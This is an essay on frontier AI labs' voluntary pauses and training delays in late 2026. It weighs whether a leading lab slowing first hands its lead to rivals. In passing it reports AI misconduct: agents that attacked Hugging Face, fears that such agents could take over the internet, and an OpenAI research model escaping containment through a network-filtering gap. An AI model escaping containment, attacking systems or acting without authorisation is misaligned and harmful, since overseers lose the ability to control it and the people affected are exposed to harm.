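The day after the launch, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more careful. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. This is only one person's opinion, but few people have worked at both companies.

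By 11 September, Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The next morning, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

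Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how more dangerous ones would go wrong. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, but the other two steps depended on other people.

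Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed by lunchtime, and Hassabis endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. Altman also said he would commit to similar outside oversight.

Late that night David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the biggest companies. He wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

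Sacks also argued that day that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought unwise. But he was right that either company was free to delay training its next model. His dare didn't cover agreements between companies, though. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to.

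### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused again within about a week. On 20 September one of its research models escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company stopped training its most advanced models until 1 October. On 28 September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

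Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Waiting could be a real sacrifice, though a company with such heavy losses had other reasons to wait. OpenAI also kept selling new models. It was selling a cheaper model related to Astra by 29 September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 November. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promised proposals for pacing "soon".

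Anthropic began working with outside evaluators and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, setting a new record. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company also promised that whenever it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help make later ones more capable.

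Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's policy probably didn't require it either, since OpenAI had just matched Fable 5.2, leaving Anthropic without a significant lead. The delay is therefore the closest thing so far to a voluntary first move, though Amodei still called pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

Google and xAI seem to have announced nothing comparable, despite what Hassabis and Musk said in September. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. Self-improvement was the first danger named in the essay Hassabis had endorsed.

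### Whether a pause hands over the lead

The most serious argument against a duty to slow down first is that a leader's pause would let less careful rivals take the lead. If so, the pause would make everyone less safe, and nobody can have a duty to do that. The argument works only if some rival is close enough to overtake the leader, keeps going while the leader pauses, and is less careful.

Rivals did keep going. Anthropic openly declined to match OpenAI's August pause, and its own delay came two months after OpenAI's second pause. But the pauses did OpenAI little visible harm. Two weeks after announcing the first one, it released Astra, which no rival beat for about ten weeks. The second pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 may have helped Anthropic take the record in November, though Anthropic might have taken it anyway, and OpenAI matched it about two weeks later.

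That summer, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5, then the leading public model, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. It still took in far more revenue than OpenAI between July and September. The suspension stopped sales but not research, so it shows that a leader can keep its customers through a few weeks' absence. It doesn't show whether a leader could keep its technical lead if it paused research.

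The lead also probably didn't pass to a less careful company. When OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic overtook it, and Anthropic has at least as good a claim to be careful. Each lab tends to think the others are more reckless, and at least some of them must be wrong. The argument that slowing down gives the lead to a less careful company is stronger when the rival is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a safety report, but it rests mostly on competition from China.

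Amodei said the democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. By Raschka's calculation in early December, the best freely downloadable model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of that, and a second would use up almost all the rest. The real lead is probably longer, because American labs have stronger models they haven't released. Epoch AI's earlier average of seven months would also leave much more room.

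Either way, the lead is too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Even seven months would cover only part of it. By his own reasoning, most of the extra time has to come from an agreement that includes China, and no American company can provide it by slowing down first.

So the argument is a good reason to reject a duty to stop alone for a long time, but a weak reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks. Going first seems to work better for some kinds of restraint than for others. Altman promised outside oversight within a day of Amodei's announcement, and a voluntary White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry. Companies can let evaluators in with little sacrifice, and outsiders can easily see when they do. Delaying the training of a model is a much bigger sacrifice, and so far no rival has quickly copied a company that did it.

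Anthropic has less reason to protect first place than it might have. Amodei (2026) admitted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but also makes rivals more likely to copy a company's safety practices. He added in a footnote that a company has some of this influence even when it isn't leading. If he is right, Anthropic could fall to second place and still do much of what it says it was founded to do.

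Anthropic's six-week delay will test this better than OpenAI's pauses did, but Anthropic has not begun to train the delayed model, and any loss of position will show only when that model comes out. Anthropic plans to start training again in January, so OpenAI and Google have until then to announce a matching delay.
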